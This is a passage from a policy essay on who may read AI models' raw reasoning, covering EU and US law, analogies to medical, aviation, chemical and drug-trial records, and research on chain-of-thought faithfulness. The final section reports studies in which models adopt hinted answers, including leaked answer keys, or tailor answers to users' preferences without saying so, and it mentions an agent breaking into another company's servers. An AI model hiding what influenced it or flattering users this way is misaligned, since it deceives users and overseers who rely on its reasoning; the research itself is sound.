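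Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to supply clear instructions, according to RGPD's *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers*. A summary or a list of the main factors might satisfy this. The duties in Articles 12 and 13 apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

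The European Commission's powers over companies that make general-purpose models matter more for raw reasoning. Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, it can demand the documentation that the Act requires these companies to prepare, and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether they comply. It must state the purpose of the request and set a deadline, and it can fine a company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

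If that information is not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. *Article 92* lets the Commission appoint independent experts and request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Those other means are important because an ordinary API account with OpenAI or Anthropic returns only a summary of the model's reasoning. Neither article mentions reasoning, but the wording seems broad enough to cover it.

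The Commission can use these powers only to check compliance with the Act or to investigate systemic risks. The Act does not require developers to justify hiding a model's reasoning from users, so the Commission could demand a company's reasons only by connecting the request to an existing duty, such as the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. Article 91 has applied only since 2 August 2026, so there is little practice to go by.

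The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to protecting readability. It is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. The code gives a chain of thought becoming less legible to humans as an example of a change that such a report may have to cover. According to Constantin, the code turns the reporting that Pachocki and his co-authors asked for into a filing to the AI Office. This gives the office early warning, but a signatory can comply by reporting that its model's reasoning has become harder to read. Users would not normally see the report. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

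### American state laws and the White House accord

The United States has no federal statute on the subject, but three states have passed laws on the most powerful models. LaRoche's *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* compares California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three require developers to report certain safety incidents to the state. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and models that took a great deal of computing to train must also publish a framework describing their safety standards. Illinois adds an annual independent audit.

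LaRoche criticizes the laws for requiring a report without determining what investigation follows or what evidence the developer must keep. SB 53 requires developers to keep unredacted versions of the safety documents they publish with redactions, but this requirement doesn't cover a transcript of what an agent wrote before it broke into another company's servers. A developer could therefore report an incident on time and then delete the reasoning that would explain it.

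| Law or code | Keeping the reasoning | Access for officials or outside experts | Keeping it readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Event logs for at least six months, with no mention of reasoning | Authorities can request the logs | No duty |
| AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | No duty | The Commission can demand information and model access | No duty |
| EU code of practice | No specific duty | Reports to the AI Office | A signatory may have to report a decline |
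| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No rule on evidence after an incident | Incident reports | No duty |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No rule on evidence after an incident | Incident reports and an annual audit | No duty |

SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. For models that companies use internally, IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* offers a single reporting standard that would meet the requirements of both laws and the EU code. The model at the centre of the Hugging Face incident was an internal model, since OpenAI had not intended to release it.

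On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. An auditor might ask to read raw reasoning, but a company could legally refuse because the accord is voluntary.

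Congress is considering a firmer measure, the FRONTIER Act. The bipartisan House bill, which OpenAI supports, would place outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). These evaluators could read raw reasoning on the premises, with little risk of distillation.

### Compelled speech and trade secrets

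An American legislature that wanted to go further would face the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as suppress it. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to make advertisers include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services, if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome. A rule that developers must disclose how many reasoning tokens they billed, or label summaries as summaries, would probably meet that test.

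A duty to display raw reasoning is harder to classify under compelled-speech law, because the text can be false or offensive and the developer may disagree with all of it. Courts have also not settled whether a model's output is the developer's speech. If it isn't, the compelled-speech objection is much weaker.

Requiring developers to send a model's reasoning to an official instead of the public can still raise a compelled-speech problem. California once required social media companies to report to its attorney general how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that this probably compelled the companies to speak on controversial subjects. The state can answer that a transcript of what an agent did is closer to a company's accounts than to its opinions on hate speech. A duty to retain transcripts should face the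 least difficulty, since it doesn't require companies to say anything.

Developers could also argue that a disclosure law takes their property. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) is the leading case. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data in order to sell pesticides, and it objected when the agency could use the data to assess rivals' products and disclose some of it to the public. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, so the government may have to pay compensation if it destroys their value. But the result depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto handed over the data:

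- For data that Monsanto submitted between 1972 and 1978 and marked as secret, the law guaranteed confidentiality, so disclosure could be a taking.
- For data that it submitted after 1978, the law stated openly how the agency might use and disclose it. Monsanto had accepted those terms in return for permission to sell, so it had no claim.

A law on raw reasoning would therefore be safer if it stated from the start who may read the text and for what purpose. Confidential access for a regulator keeps the reasoning largely secret, whereas compulsory publication would end that secrecy, and a state cannot count on the argument that a company accepts any condition by doing business there. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), another federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish each cigarette brand's ingredients.

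xAI has brought both arguments against a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train their models. It sued in December 2025, claiming that the law took its trade secrets and compelled it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. That is encouraging for supporters of disclosure, but a ruling at this stage does not decide who wins. A summary of training data also reveals much less to a rival than the raw reasoning would.

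### Whether a regulator could do the job

To apply even a lawful rule, an agency would have to hire specialists whom developers also want, and it would have far more text than it could read. METR and Redwood needed six days on site to study one incident, even with OpenAI's cooperation. A regulator would have to rely on samples and on software that flags suspicious passages, as the developers do. But it can use outside experts, as Article 92 allows the Commission to do, and it doesn't need to understand every model to check whether a company kept its records.

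Evaluators also need somebody with the power to order a correction when they find that a developer's summaries leave out an agent's mistakes. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group, has said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

Leaks are a more serious worry for raw reasoning than for most records. The companies that the American security agencies accuse of distillation would have good reason to attack an agency that held millions of chains of thought from several leading developers. The agency can reduce the risk by having its inspectors read the text at the developer's premises and take away only the passages they need as evidence.

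Rules may also outlast the technique they were written for. A law that defined reasoning as text between particular markers would not cover a model that reasoned in another form, and a law that banned other forms might block a safer design. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, argued more generally in an interview quoted by Dog Shirt Daily's *Yeah, No* that lawmakers should regulate outcomes rather than the specifics of today's models. Tomek Korbak, lead author of the 2025 paper, said in a talk titled *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* that most policy interventions on monitorability involve complex trade-offs. The co-author who wrote about neuralese remained undecided, and thought there was a real risk that efforts to preserve chains of thought would backfire.

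A regulator could set an outcome rule requiring a developer to be able to reconstruct, after a serious incident, what its system did and what led to it. Today a company would do so mainly with the chain of thought. If someone found a reliable way to read activations, the company could use that instead without a change to the rule. But the rule would be vague, and developers and regulators would argue over what counts as an adequate reconstruction. Delaney and colleagues also want researchers outside the companies to work on ways to monitor newer designs, in case attempts to preserve the current ones fail.

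Regulators can also come to serve the companies they regulate. In a September 2026 paper, Bogen and others warn of this capture and of "regulatory moats", rules that large companies can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't. An annual audit costs OpenAI a trivial share of its revenue but could burden a start-up heavily, which is presumably why the state laws reserve some duties for the largest developers. They also note that industry proposals mostly concern catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights. An agency designed with the leading developers' help might therefore review a lot of reasoning about cyberattacks but none about rejecting a tenant.

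Sriram Krishnan, as he was leaving his post as a White House adviser on AI, argued that a central AI agency would slow the industry down because developers would need lawyers before they could release anything. *AI #176 Part 2*, an issue of the newsletter thezvi, quoted him and replied that the alternative in practice was an opaque and arbitrary process. In June 2026 the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House had reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that the government lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations, and calls for Congress to create an expert agency with rules on safety testing and transparency. Such an agency could make bad rules about what users see of a model's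 reasoning, but it would have to publish them, and a developer or a user could challenge them in court.

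## How medicine, aviation, chemicals and drug approval decide who sees what

Lawmakers and agencies have already had to decide who may read records that their holders would rather keep private. Borrowers got the reasons for their credit scores but not the formula. Disputes over doctors' notes, cockpit recordings, the ingredients of industrial chemicals and the full reports of drug trials each ended differently. Opponents of disclosure argued, much as AI developers do now, that readers would misunderstand the record, rivals would exploit it, or whoever made it would become less frank.

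### Patients and their doctors' notes

A doctor's note records what the patient reported, what the doctor found and suspects, and what should happen next. For most of the twentieth century, American doctors treated these notes as their own working papers. Many thought patients would be confused by the abbreviations, frightened by a disease the doctor was only ruling out, or offended by a blunt description. In 1973 Budd Shenkin and David Warner proposed in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the law require doctors and hospitals to give every patient a copy of the record automatically, but American law did not come close to that for nearly fifty years.

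Patients' federal right to see their medical records comes from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). Congress told the Department of Health and Human Services to write privacy rules if Congress had not passed its own by August 1999, and Congress missed the deadline. Under the department's rule, which most providers had to follow from April 2003, patients can inspect their records and get copies, normally within 30 days. A clinician can refuse if reading the record is reasonably likely to endanger the life or physical safety of the patient or someone else, but not just because it might upset the patient. The patient can ask for another professional to review the refusal.

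The main exception covers psychotherapy notes, a therapist's own notes on what people said in a counselling session. They are protected only if the therapist keeps them apart from the rest of the file. The department reasoned that such notes help the therapist remember the conversation and are of little use to anyone else. It kept the exception narrow, so the patient can still read the diagnosis, symptoms, treatment plan, prognosis, prescriptions and test results, which belong to the ordinary record. Much like a customer of OpenAI or Anthropic, she gets the conclusions without the working, but federal rules list what the therapist can't withhold.

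Patients who had a right to request their records still had to fill in forms and wait. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress prohibited "information blocking", meaning practices that unreasonably interfere with access to electronic health information. The department's rules took effect on 5 April 2021. They first covered eight kinds of clinical note, including progress notes and the written part of pathology reports, and since October 2022 they have covered nearly all of the electronic record. Hospitals have generally complied by posting a note to the patient's online account as soon as the clinician signs it. Psychotherapy notes remain exempt.

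By then there was evidence on what happens when patients can read the notes. In the OpenNotes project, 105 primary care doctors in Massachusetts, Pennsylvania and Washington State let their patients read visit notes online for a year. *Inviting Patients to Read Their Doctors' Notes* (Delbanco, Walker and colleagues, 2012) reported how often patients opened notes and sent messages, along with survey results from patients and doctors. The study had no randomised control group.

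Of the 13,564 patients who had a note to read, 82 percent opened at least one. The researchers gave most survey results as a range across the three sites:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Patients who felt more in control of their care | 77 to 87 percent |
| Patients on medication who said they took it more reliably | 60 to 78 percent |
| Patients whom the notes confused, worried or offended | 1 to 8 percent |
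| Patients with concerns about privacy | 26 to 36 percent |
| Doctors who reported longer visits | 0 to 5 percent |
| Doctors who took more time over writing notes | 0 to 21 percent |
| Doctors who changed the content of their notes | 3 to 36 percent |

Before the project began, Walker, Leveille and colleagues had surveyed doctors at the same sites. Of those taking part, 50 to 58 percent thought open notes would make patients worry more, as did 88 to 92 percent of those who had declined. But at the end of the year, 99 percent of the patients who answered a survey wanted to keep reading notes, and no doctor chose to stop sharing them.

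These results probably make the idea look better than it is, because the doctors were volunteers and only 41 percent of patients answered the final survey. Up to about a third of doctors reported changing what they wrote, but this is hard to interpret because it relies on their own accounts. A change could improve a note, such as replacing an insulting abbreviation, or make it less useful to the next doctor, such as leaving out a suspicion of cancer. We can't tell from the survey how often each happened. By the project's own count, about 50 million patients could read their notes by 2020, so the federal rules extended a practice that many hospitals had already adopted.

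### Cockpit voice recordings

A cockpit voice recorder picks up the pilots' conversation, their radio calls and the background noise. Investigators can work out an engine's speed or a system failure from the noise alone. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, first required recorders in 1964, calling them "a valuable tool in the investigation of accidents", as a witness recalled at a National Transportation Safety Board hearing (NTSB, 2004). The NTSB investigates crashes and is independent of the FAA.

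The pilots' main union, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), objected from the start. According to ALPA's *Cockpit Image Recorders Not Needed Or Wanted* (2004), the union warned in 1963 that recordings would invade pilots' privacy and that employers and the FAA would use them to punish crews. It wanted a rule limiting their use to accident investigation and keeping them from the public. The FAA agreed not to use recordings in its own enforcement cases but did not restrict employers.

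Pilots also feared that people would misread cockpit recordings, as AI developers fear that users will misread a model's reasoning. In early 1982 they protested when the NTSB published the cockpit transcript from an Air Florida crash in Washington a few weeks before its public hearings. A union spokesman told The Christian Science Monitor's *Inside Report (3)* that a recording was incomplete evidence by itself, and that people would try "to read tea leaves with it". That year Congress exempted recordings from freedom of information requests and delayed publication of the relevant parts of transcripts until the hearing or 60 days after the accident.

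The stricter law grew out of a crash in Dallas in August 1988. While taxiing, the crew of Delta flight 1141 joked about the flight attendants' dating habits so that the talk would be on the recorder "in case we crash". They then took off with the wing flaps and slats wrongly set, and 14 people died. The crew survived. A year later, a court ordered the tape's release, and the evening news played it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989), the union threatened to tell its members to switch off their recorders, but withdrew the threat once the government promised to seek a law against releasing the audio.

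Congress passed that law in 1990. Under its current version, 49 U.S.C. § 1114(c), the NTSB may not publish any part of a cockpit recording, but it must publish the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant to the accident. It must do so at the public hearing or, if there is none, when most of the other factual reports go into the public file. The public therefore gets a transcript edited by an investigator with no stake in how the accident reflects on the airline or the crew.

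The union had wanted to keep recordings out of lawsuits too, but the constitutional right to a fair trial prevented this. Under section 1154 of the same U.S. Code title, a judge must review the material in private before giving a party more than the published transcript. The judge can release further parts of the transcript only if the party could not otherwise get a fair trial, and can release the recording itself only if those parts would not be enough. The party can use the material only in that lawsuit, and the court must seal any of it that becomes evidence.

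Most other countries work from Annex 13, the accident investigation standard of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. According to ICAO's *Manual on Protection of Safety Information* (2016), cockpit audio must never be released to the public. Transcripts, witness statements and similar records stay within the investigation unless a designated authority, often a court, decides that the benefit of releasing them outweighs the harm to future investigations. Investigators can still quote a transcript in their final report where it is relevant to their analysis. *ICAO provisions on the protection of accident/incident investigation records* (Desjardin, 2020) put worldwide implementation of the legal ban on releasing recordings at about 49 percent.

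#### The argument from candour

ICAO's main reason for secrecy is that people who fear exposure will stop cooperating, and investigators will then learn less. This is convincing for witness statements, since a mechanic who expects to read his words in a newspaper can say less. It is weaker for cockpit recordings, because pilots can't decline to be recorded and have to talk to each other to fly the aircraft. The Delta crew knew the recorder was running, joked about it and kept talking.

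There is little direct evidence that recording silences pilots, but unions have kept claiming that it does. After a Colgan Air crash killed 50 people near Buffalo in February 2009, the airline proposed using recordings to prevent accidents. The pilots' union's safety chief told FlightGlobal that the recordings should "remain a sacred cow" for investigations. When a senator proposed letting airlines monitor recordings, the union predicted a "chilling effect" on conversation, according to Safety+Health's *Pilots association opposes monitoring of flight recorders*.

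The FAA weighed the claim again this year, when it raised the minimum cockpit voice recording time on newly built aircraft from two hours to 25. The NTSB had listed 14 events between 2003 and 2018 in which the relevant recording no longer existed, and at least 14 more since. In one of them, in 2017, an Air Canada jet nearly landed on an occupied taxiway in San Francisco, and the recorder overwrote the approach before the airline learned how serious the incident was.

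Thirty-seven of the 114 comments on the FAA's proposal to require 25-hour cockpit voice recorders in new aircraft raised privacy concerns. The Teamsters union and four individuals argued that crews would censor themselves, which could cause accidents. In *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), the FAA answered that the investigators' need outweighed these concerns, and that nobody had reported the agency misusing a recording. It did not try to measure the effect on crews' conversation, and it conceded that it has no control over what an airline does with a recorder once investigators have returned it.

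The pilots' case for keeping screams and hesitations private is about dignity. In 1989 the union's president, Henry Duffy, said that no pilot wanted the public to hear colleagues' "agonized screams" before they died. This reason holds even if recording has no effect on how crews talk, and it explains why the law allows the words to be released but not the sound.

#### A picture of the sound

In May 2026, the separation of cockpit audio from published text failed to keep the audio private. Investigators of a UPS cargo crash in Louisville, which had killed three crew and 12 people on the ground, could not identify a ringing noise on the recording and published an image of the audio's frequencies. Spokane Public Radio's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026) reported that a man who makes electrical turbines turned the image back into sound in about ten minutes with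 AI coding tools. He did not share the result, but others posted theirs.

The NTSB closed public access to the files of nearly all its investigations while it checked for similar images. *A PDF let the internet hear the final words in the cockpit* (Skores, 2026) reports that, according to a spokesperson, nobody had known this was possible. The agency has since restored most of the files. An engineer and pilot who had first pointed out the possibility said the crew sounded calmer on the audio than in the transcript. Publishing only the text can therefore be unfair to the people it is meant to protect. The episode also showed that a harmless-looking by-product can reveal a protected record. AI developers face the same problem when outsiders reconstruct hidden reasoning.

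### Ingredients of workplace chemicals

American workers who handle a hazardous chemical are entitled to a safety data sheet, which describes its hazards, the symptoms of exposure and first aid. A manufacturer may want to leave an ingredient's name off the sheet. LSU Law's *Trade Secrets* explains that firms often keep a chemical process secret instead of patenting it, because the patent would reveal too much or because the process is too similar to known ones to qualify. The method usually matters more than the ingredients, but sometimes a chemical's name is enough for a competitor to copy the product.

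The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued the first version of the rule in 1983. It let firms keep an ingredient secret, and outside an emergency only health professionals could ask what it was. The United Steelworkers union sued, and in 1985 a federal appeals court upheld most of the rule but rejected two parts of its secrecy provisions. Firms could no longer keep an ingredient secret if competitors could readily identify it by analysing the product, and workers and their representatives had to be allowed to ask about ingredients too. OSHA (1985) rewrote the rule to comply.

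Under paragraph (i) of the current hazard communication standard (29 CFR 1910.1200), a firm can withhold an ingredient's name or exact concentration if it can support its claim of secrecy. It must still disclose the chemical's properties and effects, and state on the safety data sheet that information has been withheld. A customer who receives an AI model's answer without its reasoning often gets no such notice.

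Suppose a worker arrives at a hospital with burns from a degreaser whose safety data sheet lists an ingredient as a trade secret. If the doctor needs the ingredient's name for emergency treatment, the firm must supply it immediately and can ask for a written statement of need and a confidentiality agreement only afterwards. According to NOAA's *Trade Secrets*, a government training page, the treating physician or nurse decides whether there is an emergency, not the firm, which holds the information and has a commercial interest in it. The duty has also covered secret concentrations since OSHA revised the standard in 2012, according to OSHAcademy's *Trade Secrets*. Before then, firms never had to reveal them, even to a doctor.

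Outside emergencies, a health professional, a worker or a worker's representative has to ask in writing and name one of seven occupational health needs, such as measuring exposure, choosing protective equipment or studying the chemical's long-term effects. The request must explain why the information on the data sheet isn't enough, and the person asking must agree to keep the chemical's name confidential. The agreement can provide for damages if the name is disclosed, but the firm can't demand a bond. A firm that refuses must give its reasons in writing within 30 days, and the person who asked can take the dispute to OSHA.

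The system relies on firms to claim secrecy honestly, because nobody checks a claim until somebody challenges it. In Canada, by contrast, a supplier has to file its claim with the government and print the registration details on the data sheet. Experience under a separate American law, the Toxic Substances Control Act, suggests that unchecked claims multiply. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that about 95 percent of companies' notices to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about new chemicals included information they claimed as confidential. In 2016 Congress required companies to justify many such claims and the EPA to review them.

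Still, few people may need the missing name. *Hazard Communication System Citation Prevention*, a guide in the trade magazine EC&M, advises employers that they probably won't have to reveal a trade secret, since the data sheet already covers the chemical's effects. That information is enough for choosing gloves, but it is less useful to a researcher who wants to know whether one ingredient, sold under twenty brand names, is causing cancer at twenty different plants.

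### Drug trials and the Tamiflu dispute

A company that wants to sell a new drug sends regulators a clinical study report on each trial. The report contains the trial's plan, methods, results and accounts of serious side effects, and it can run to thousands of pages, while a journal article on the same trial may have ten pages. For decades regulators in Europe and the United States read the full reports and treated them as the companies' confidential property. Companies argued that releasing the reports would show rivals how they design trials and deal with regulators, and might help a competitor win approval in another country.

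Governments stockpiled Tamiflu, Roche's influenza drug, against a pandemic. Britain alone spent £424 million on it, according to the National Audit Office. Much of the case for stockpiling was that the drug prevented complications such as pneumonia. In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that a review by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, had based this claim on a pooled analysis of ten company trials, only two of which had appeared in journals.

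The Cochrane reviewers asked Roche for the data. Roche offered access under a confidentiality agreement that would have stopped them from disclosing even that the agreement existed, and the reviewers refused to sign. Roche then released parts of the reports, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) supplied more in 2011. The reviewers got the complete set from Roche only in 2013, after more than three years of public pressure led by the medical journal *BMJ*.

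In their new review, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (2014), Jefferson, Jones and colleagues found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. They found no significant reduction in hospital admissions and no reliable evidence on pneumonia, because the trials had not defined or diagnosed it consistently. The drug also caused nausea and vomiting.

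Full access to the trial data did not end the argument over oseltamivir. *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults* (Dobson et al., 2015) pooled data on individual patients from nine Roche trials and found a 63 percent lower risk of hospital admission with the drug among people who had tested positive for influenza. Roche paid for the work through a grant to the foundation that ran it. Dobson's team and Cochrane's reviewers disagree mainly about whom to count. The reviewers included everyone who entered the trials with flu-like symptoms, since a doctor prescribing the drug seldom knows who has influenza. They also suspected that the drug interfered with the test. Outsiders can now follow this dispute and take a side, which they couldn't do in 2009.

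The regulators' part in this case counts against the view that confidential review is enough. The FDA (the US Food and Drug Administration) had concluded years earlier that Roche had not shown that the drug prevented complications, and this conclusion appeared on the American label. The European label described a reduction in complications. Neither agency published the underlying reports, so doctors and health ministries could not find out why two expert agencies had reached different conclusions.

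#### Europe's policy of publication

In 2007 Peter Gøtzsche and Anders Jørgensen of the Nordic Cochrane Centre in Copenhagen asked the EMA for the reports on two slimming drugs. The agency refused, citing the companies' commercial interests. The researchers complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies and found against the agency in 2010. As a result, the agency began to release reports on request.

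In October 2014 the EMA adopted a further policy, Policy 0070, under which it publishes reports without waiting for a request. It does so once an application has been approved, refused or withdrawn. Companies must remove details that could identify patients. They can also propose deletions on commercial grounds, but the agency decides which to accept. Anyone who registers can read the reports on screen, and people who identify themselves can download them for non-commercial research. Users must promise not to use the reports to get a drug approved.

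The first release, in October 2016, covered two drugs and ran to about 260,000 pages. The agency suspended the policy in December 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam. It made an exception for Covid-19 medicines and resumed publication in September 2023, starting with new active substances. A right that depends on an agency's staffing can evidently lapse for nearly five years without being repealed.

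Companies challenged the release policy in court and lost on the main point. In *PTC Therapeutics International v EMA* (2020), the Court of Justice ruled that no general presumption of confidentiality covers clinical study reports, so a company has to show how releasing a particular passage would harm it. The same court ruled similarly on trade secrets in the Austrian credit-scoring case.

#### The American practice

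The FDA publishes much more of its own reasoning than of the companies' reports. After approving a drug, it posts its reviewers' analyses, which are often detailed and sometimes critical, and since July 2025 it has also published letters rejecting applications. A 2007 law requires companies to post summary results for most trials on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov. The companies' full reports on an approved drug generally stay confidential until secrecy has lost most of its commercial value, for instance when a generic version could first win approval.

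In 2018 the FDA tried publishing parts of clinical study reports when the company agreed. Companies had little to gain from volunteering, and only one took part, with one prostate cancer drug. The agency ended the experiment in 2020.

Vaccines and other biological products come under a different rule, which makes safety and effectiveness data available on request as soon as the FDA licenses the product. But the volume of data can slow its release. When a group of scientists asked for the file on Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine, the FDA offered to process 500 pages a month. The file had at least 329,000 pages, so this would have taken more than 50 years. In January 2022 a federal judge in Texas ordered 55,000 pages a month instead.

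### Who decides, who reads and what triggers release

| Record | Who set the rule | Who can read all of it | What others get | What triggers release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's note | US health department, under acts of Congress | The patient and those treating her | Access with the patient's permission or on another legal ground | The clinician signs the note |
| Psychotherapy notes | US health department | The therapist | The patient gets the diagnosis, treatment plan and progress | The therapist's choice |
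| Cockpit recording | Congress | Investigators, and a party to a lawsuit if a fair trial requires it | Relevant parts of the transcript | The public hearing, or publication of most other factual reports |
| Secret chemical ingredient | OSHA, corrected by a court | The firm, a treating clinician, and others who show a need | Hazards and effects | A medical emergency or a justified written request |
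| Trial report in Europe | EMA, prompted by the Ombudsman | The agency | The report with deletions | The application ends |
| Trial report in the United States | Congress and the FDA | The agency | The FDA's reviews and summary results | For most drugs, loss of commercial value; for biological products, a licence and a request |

In each of these fields, a body other than the record's holder sets the main rule, though a chemical firm first claims secrecy and a therapist can withhold private notes. The rule-makers also left much to the judgement of individual professionals. An emergency doctor can override a trade secret claim, and an NTSB investigator chooses which lines of a transcript are relevant. Neither works for the company whose information is at stake, whereas an AI developer's own staff decide how to summarise its model's reasoning.

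Access is widest where competitors have the least to gain from copying. Patients can see all their notes immediately, because nobody could use them to build a rival hospital. A chemical's name can be very valuable to a competitor, and only people with a particular need can have it. Anyone can read Europe's drug trial reports despite their commercial value, but drug companies have another protection. For several years after approval, European and American law stops rivals from relying on a company's trial data to get their own versions approved, even if they have read it. AI developers have no equivalent beyond their contracts, so publishing raw reasoning would harm them more commercially than publishing a trial report harms a drug company.

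Pilots have a claim to privacy that an AI model lacks. They are recorded by a microphone at work, unlike people in most other jobs, and *Protection of Safety Information Sources*, an aviation safety reference page, gives this as the reason for special protection. They also have families, colleagues and careers. An AI model has no comparable claim, so a developer can't use the pilots' argument on its behalf. The people whose details appear in the model's reasoning do have a claim to privacy, but they are more like patients in a drug trial, whose identities Europe protects by removing them from the published report. The candour argument's prediction that writers write differently when they have an audience could still apply to a model if its developer trained it to please that audience.

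The other large difference is quantity. A crash leaves one recording and a trial usually leaves one main report, and nobody can produce another on demand. But anyone with an account can have a model write new reasoning on any subject, as often as they can pay for it. If developers had to release reasoning as routinely as hospitals release notes, a rival could choose the questions and collect as many chains of thought as it liked. If they had to release it only after an accident or in an emergency, the rival would get very few and could not choose which.

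American law compels a chemical firm to disclose a secret ingredient when a patient's treatment depends on it, even though a single disclosure can end the trade secret for good. An AI developer would risk less by disclosing one chain of thought about one disputed decision. A competitor would learn very little from it, since distillation takes far more than one example.

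## Whether seeing the reasoning helps the people who read it

Supporters of the market expect customers to pay for visible reasoning, and supporters of a right to an explanation think seeing the reasoning could help a lawyer for someone refused a loan. Developers warn that it may mislead people. All three are claims about how the reasoning affects those who read it, and researchers have begun to test them.

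People read a chain of thought either to check an answer or to find out why the model gave it. A student who wants to know whether 21 is the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 can check each line of the working, even if the model reached its answer some other way. A loan applicant who wants to know why a bank's model turned her down needs the chain of thought to give the real cause, which it may not do.

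### Whether the text names the real cause

The best-known test of faithfulness is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which Anthropic researchers published in 2025. They gave models multiple-choice questions from two standard collections, on general academic knowledge and graduate-level science, first without a hint and then with one, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

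In the remaining cases, a reader would have seen a plausible argument for the hinted answer but no mention of the professor. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, so length is not a sign of honesty. When the researchers rewarded a model for using hints during training, it used them more often but mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models from nine companies and institutes, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of those cases, with rates ranging from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

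Much of this apparent progress comes from differences in method. DeepSeek-R1 was in both experiments, and it scored 39 percent in Anthropic's and 74.8 percent in Young's. Young's hints were blunter, his judge accepted a wider range of mentions, and the hosted copy of R1 may have changed in the meantime. The choice of judge alone can change a score greatly. With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3 percent, while a combination of keyword search and three other models scored the same text at 98.9 percent. Comparisons within one experiment are safer, and in one of these the newer DeepSeek model scored 15 points higher than R1. Larger models were not consistently more faithful than smaller ones.

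The kind of hint also mattered. This table leaves out a sixth kind, reordering the options, which seldom changed a model's answer.

| What the model read | Share of switches in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data tags attached to the question list this as the answer | 69.9% |
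| The automated grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone found this answer through unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The models disclosed hints that looked like cheating more often than they disclosed social pressure. Ordinary users rarely give a model stolen answer keys, but they often reveal which answer they hope to get.

The newest open-weight models have a similar weakness. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 of them, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. They asked contested questions, such as whether a county board should vote to resettle Afghan refugees, and included signs of what the user would like to hear. The signs were either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them,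 and they came either in the user's message or through a tool. Among the answers that followed the user's preference, the researchers counted how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer.

All 15 models were less likely to state that they were tailoring their answer to a preference when they had to infer it, and when it came through a tool rather than in the user's message. The gap between the user's message and the tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Instructing the models to name the source of everything they relied on narrowed the gap in unstated tailoring for seven models and widened it for four. Agents get much of their information through tools, so their reasoning may be least complete where people most want to know what influenced them.

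Gema and colleagues also gave the transcripts to a capable AI model, GPT-5.6-Luna, and asked it to spot the tailored answers. Given the question, answer and reasoning, it rated a tailored answer as more likely to be tailored than an untailored one about 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Without the reasoning, its score fell by only one or two points when the preference had come from the user's message, and did not fall measurably when the preference had come through a tool.

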